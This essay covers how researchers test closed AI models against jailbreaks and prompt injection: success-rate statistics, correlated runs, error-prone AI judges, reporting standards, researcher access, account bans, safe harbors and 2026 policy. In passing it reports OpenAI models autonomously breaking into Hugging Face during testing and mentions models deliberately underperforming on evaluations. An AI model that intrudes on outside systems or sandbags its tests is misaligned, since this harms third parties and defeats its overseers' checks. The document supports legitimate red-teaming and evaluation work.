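An attack that works nearly 6% of the time would still fail 50 times in a row in one test out of 20. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same upper limit. The last column below shows what a persistent attacker could expect if the true rate were at that limit.

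| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

Repeated attempts can break a system even when its measured attack success rate is low. Claude Opus 4.5's rate in Gray Swan's second contest was 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

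That calculation fails if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. If an attack works 5% of the time in one scenario and never in nine others, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but 1,000 attempts on a scenario picked at random have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A report should therefore give the number of scenarios broken as well as the average rate.

### Why repeated runs on 20 tasks are not independent

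Hofer and colleagues replayed injections on closed models in 480 runs per model, but those runs covered only 20 task pairs, and the 24 runs on each pair had a lot in common. If an agent always asks for confirmation before sending money, all 24 runs on a banking task may fail for that one reason.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if all runs on a task have the same result. The number of independent runs that would give about the same information is

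effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ)

If all 480 runs had failed, the conclusion would depend heavily on ρ.

| ρ | Effective runs | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 145 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

In the team's direct attacks on GPT-5, all the successes came from 30% of the task pairs, which suggests that the correlation between repeated runs on the same pair is near 0.1 or higher. At 0.1, testing 240 pairs twice each would give about three times as much information as testing 20 pairs 24 times each, for the same number of queries. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how reliably an attack works.

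Even the 20 task pairs overlap, because the full study had only 16 attacker goals and some pairs must share one. The universal injections overlap further, because the team ran only four searches for them and reused the results across tasks. Those 480 runs are some evidence of how four sets of optimized tokens perform on 20 task pairs, but much weaker evidence of what a fifth search would have found.

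### When an AI judge counts failures as successes

Hofer's team used an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, to guide its attack search, and compared the judge's scores with the benchmark program's check of what the agent had done. Only 29.4% of the successes the judge reported on GPT-5 were real, compared with 52.3% on the open Qwen3-4B. The judge missed no real successes on either model.

Together with the judge's overall accuracy, which was 85.9% on GPT-5 and 53.1% on Qwen3-4B, these figures give the approximate counts per 100 attempts.

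| Target | Successes reported by the judge | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 51 |

A study that relied on this judge would have reported a success rate on GPT-5 more than three times too high. It would also have found Qwen about five times as vulnerable as GPT-5, when it was actually about nine times as vulnerable. The judge's 85.9% accuracy is lower than the 94% that a judge would have scored by calling every attack on GPT-5 a failure.

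The judge and the program disagreed partly because the judge scored whether the agent's first response showed an intention to follow the planted instruction, while the program checked whether the action had taken place. If an agent agrees to send an email but gets the address wrong, the judge scores it as a success and the program scores it as a failure.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, in which sensitivity is the share of real successes the judge catches and specificity is the share of failures it recognizes:

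true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For GPT-5, the judge's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity about 85%, so the formula corrects the judge's 20% to about 6%. On Qwen, the specificity was under 4%. Applying the judge's error rates on Qwen to GPT-5 would give a negative success rate, which is impossible. Researchers therefore need to check the judge separately on each model they compare.

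Judges can also err in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful, so it would report about 117 successful jailbreaks for every 100 real ones. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, and the worst would report six or seven successful jailbreaks for every 100 real ones.

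When few attacks on a closed system succeed, a team can have people read every response the judge flags. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because otherwise the team won't notice if the judge misses most of the harmful answers.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger come from comparing figures that measure different things. Readers can spot this problem only if a study tells them how it produced its figures. For a test on a closed system, that means stating:

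- the exact model version and the dates of the test
- the interface or product, including any cloud service in between and any filters the team knows about
- the settings, such as reasoning effort, system prompt, available tools and type of account
- the number of attempts per item, with the success rate per attempt and the share of items broken at least once
- the result for the same requests without the attack, given the same number of tries
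- how the team chose the attacks it replayed, and how often they worked again on their source model
- the judge, and its error rates on each model
- every closed system the team tried, including those on which the attack failed

Failed transfers are the easiest item to leave out. If a team compares an ineffective attack with the baseline on ten commercial models, using a test with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A paper that reported only the apparent successes would make the attack look as though it transferred.

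A report should also say whether the company blocked or suspended the account partway through. If a ban came after 60 of 200 planned attempts, the team could reasonably count the other 140 as failures in a claim about the product, because the company detected the attack and the customer got nothing from those attempts. A claim about the model can rest only on the 60 results the team has.

### Fixing the plan and repeating the test

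A team can guard against choosing its best result by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated plan before querying the closed system. Lian's team, for example, tried four settings on GPT-5 and got success rates from 1.7% to 18.7%. With a preregistered plan, readers would know which setting the team had chosen in advance. The plan names the target versions, the test items, the number of attempts, the judge and the score that will count as a success. It should also say what the team will do if the company retires a version midway.

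A public plan could lead the company to patch the weakness before the test. The team can avoid this by filing the plan privately with an archive that records the date, then releasing it with the results.

After the company updates its system, the team can run two tests. It can replay the original inputs to see whether the company has blocked them, possibly by training on those exact examples. It can also rerun the method to find new inputs, which shows whether the underlying weakness remains. If the original inputs fail but the method still finds new ones that work, the company has blocked the original examples without fixing the weakness.

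The open source model is a useful control because its weights don't change. If its measured success rate moves between the two dates, something in the test must have changed, such as a commercial model used as the judge. A team also needs roughly 200 independent attempts before the update and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 20% to 10%.

### The access researchers need

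Some questions cannot be answered through an ordinary commercial interface, however careful the test. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access different projects need. They divided this access into five kinds.

| Kind of access | What it allows | A question that needs it |
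|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending inputs automatically, reading the outputs and, in fuller versions, seeing token probabilities | Does a jailbreak from an open model work here? |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further | How many poisoned examples install a backdoor? |
| Inspecting | Reading weights, activations and gradients | How similar is the model to the surrogate internally? |
| Modifying | Changing weights or activations | Which internal signals cause a refusal? |
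| Background information | Seeing training data, earlier snapshots, related models and design details | Did chat training remove memorized text or only hide it? |

Researchers could do many evaluations of a model's behavior just by sampling its outputs. They needed background information about the model to explain that behavior, and nearly full access to it for interpretability work. Some had dropped projects because the behavior they wanted to study appeared only in large models whose internals they could not see.

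Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies offer a research interface with output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models and more information about each model. OpenAI has moved away from the first two. It provides no token probabilities on GPT-5 and has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

Stable model versions help only if the software around the model, such as filters and prompt rewriting, is stable too. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that most of the six developers it examined did not disclose enough about versions and filters for others to reproduce a study. It cites image generators from OpenAI and Google that added words to users' prompts to make the people in their images more diverse. A researcher testing such a system does not know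 exactly what text the model received.

### Terms of service and account bans

Many tests in this field break the rules of the products they examine. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to bypass its safeguards "without prior authorization from Anthropic", for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection. It also requires authorization to train a model on Claude's outputs, which would cover distilling a surrogate from Claude. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, in a copy from June 2025, prohibits business customers from bypassing safety mitigations or rate limits.

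Companies enforce such rules on a large scale. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many banned users were researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public-interest research, though enforcement seemed fairly rare. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material.

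The legal position in the US is uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and companies can sue under it. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren* that someone entitled to access information does not violate the law merely by using that access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who gets harmful output through an ordinary account has arguably broken only the terms of service. They concluded that the legal risk still discouraged research because no one could be sure of this.

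### Testing by invitation

Researchers invited by a company can get much more access to its system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: outside laboratories run their own evaluations, reviewers check OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biology compared the model with and without its safeguards. Several organizations could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

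Researchers need this access to separate a model's weaknesses from those of its filters, but to get it they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Under the contract excerpts it released, the outputs of models that are not yet public are confidential, but non-commercial research on publicly released versions is exempt from confidentiality.

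OpenAI has approved several detailed reports, including one on GPT-5 from the evaluator METR. Readers still can't tell whether testers had findings they couldn't publish, so an invited study should state who approved it and what the contract covered.

Time is another limit. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with a usage cap, so they could not run large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

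A team that has time for only 50 independent attempts cannot rule out a 5% success rate, however much access it has to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats time as a separate dimension of access, alongside access to the model and information about it, and calls for companies and evaluators to report all three in a standard form.

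### Safe harbors and disclosure

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly offered one for good-faith security research. It was unclear whether any company's protection covered safety research such as jailbreaking. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

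*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbor that would protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. A promise not to sue is of little use to a team that has lost the account it needs for testing. To keep the protection, researchers would have to disclose flaws responsibly and avoid taking sensitive data. Companies could offer it by contract without waiting for legislation.

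In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard promise of this kind for AI research. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, reports that companies adopting it agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. HackerOne wrote it partly because the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research may not cover all AI research. Adoption is voluntary, and Johnson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programs.

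Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company before they publish, so it has time to protect its customers. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson describes it, asks researchers to do only what is necessary to prove the flaw and to tell no one else about it without notice from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

Once a company fixes a reported flaw, no one can repeat the original result, so a team should finish its measurements and save the full responses before reporting it. Waiting to publish protects fewer people with an open model than with a closed one, because uncorrected copies of the open model stay in use.

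### What changed in law and policy in 2026

Outside testing in the US remains largely voluntary at the federal level. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that companies can choose whether to take part.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act includes requirements for external access, and *Expanding External Access* matches its proposed access levels to those requirements.

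An audit requirement does not by itself give a university lab permission to attack a commercial product. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that the ten state frontier AI bills it examined regulate developers, not researchers. None includes a safe harbor for security research that uses AI as a tool. Such research differs from attacking the AI itself, but the two often overlap because researchers now use AI models to write and judge attacks.

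### Why developers restrict access, and what researchers reply

Developers' main safety argument against deeper access is that it could spread dangerous abilities. Once someone has copied a model's weights or learned how to reproduce it, the developer can't undo this. Bucknall and Trager take this argument seriously and add that even small disclosures can matter. Announcing a model's size may give competitors a target, and the model's outputs alone can help them train an imitation.

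One reply to the security concern is that access can come in degrees. A company could give many researchers basic access and reserve sensitive access for a few who have shown they can keep it secure, with an independent board deciding who qualifies. It could also let researchers write their test code on a mock version of the system, then run the code on the real one and return only the results. That would address much of the concern for a fixed test, but it would not suit an attack that needs hundreds of rounds of adjustment.

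Harrington and Vermeulen report that developers withhold training data partly because of competition and partly because it might contain copyrighted or illegal material. A researcher would reply that the possibility of illegal material is a reason to let someone check the data. Audits of LAION-5B, an open collection of images, found child sexual abuse material that its users could not otherwise have known about.

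A company cannot easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal through monitoring, since both send the same prompts. One solution is to identify researchers in advance. For a public hacking event in 2023, several developers provided interfaces that allowed many more queries than usual and did not ban people for forbidden prompts. Anthropic now has verification programs that let people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. These arrangements help with some research, but a tester with adjusted safeguards is not testing the same system that ordinary customers use.

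Testing itself can also be dangerous. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A developer could cite this as a reason to keep tests of its strongest models under tight control. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that waiting for a model's public release is no longer a sufficient safeguard, because the model can cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin while the developer is still training the model.

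Researchers also object to companies deciding who may study their models. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers can favor projects that suit their own priorities or pose little commercial threat, and they propose that an independent body manage access. Bucknall and Trager make a similar suggestion but note that such a body could breach competition law or concentrate power in the leading companies. It would also have to define "research" and "researcher".
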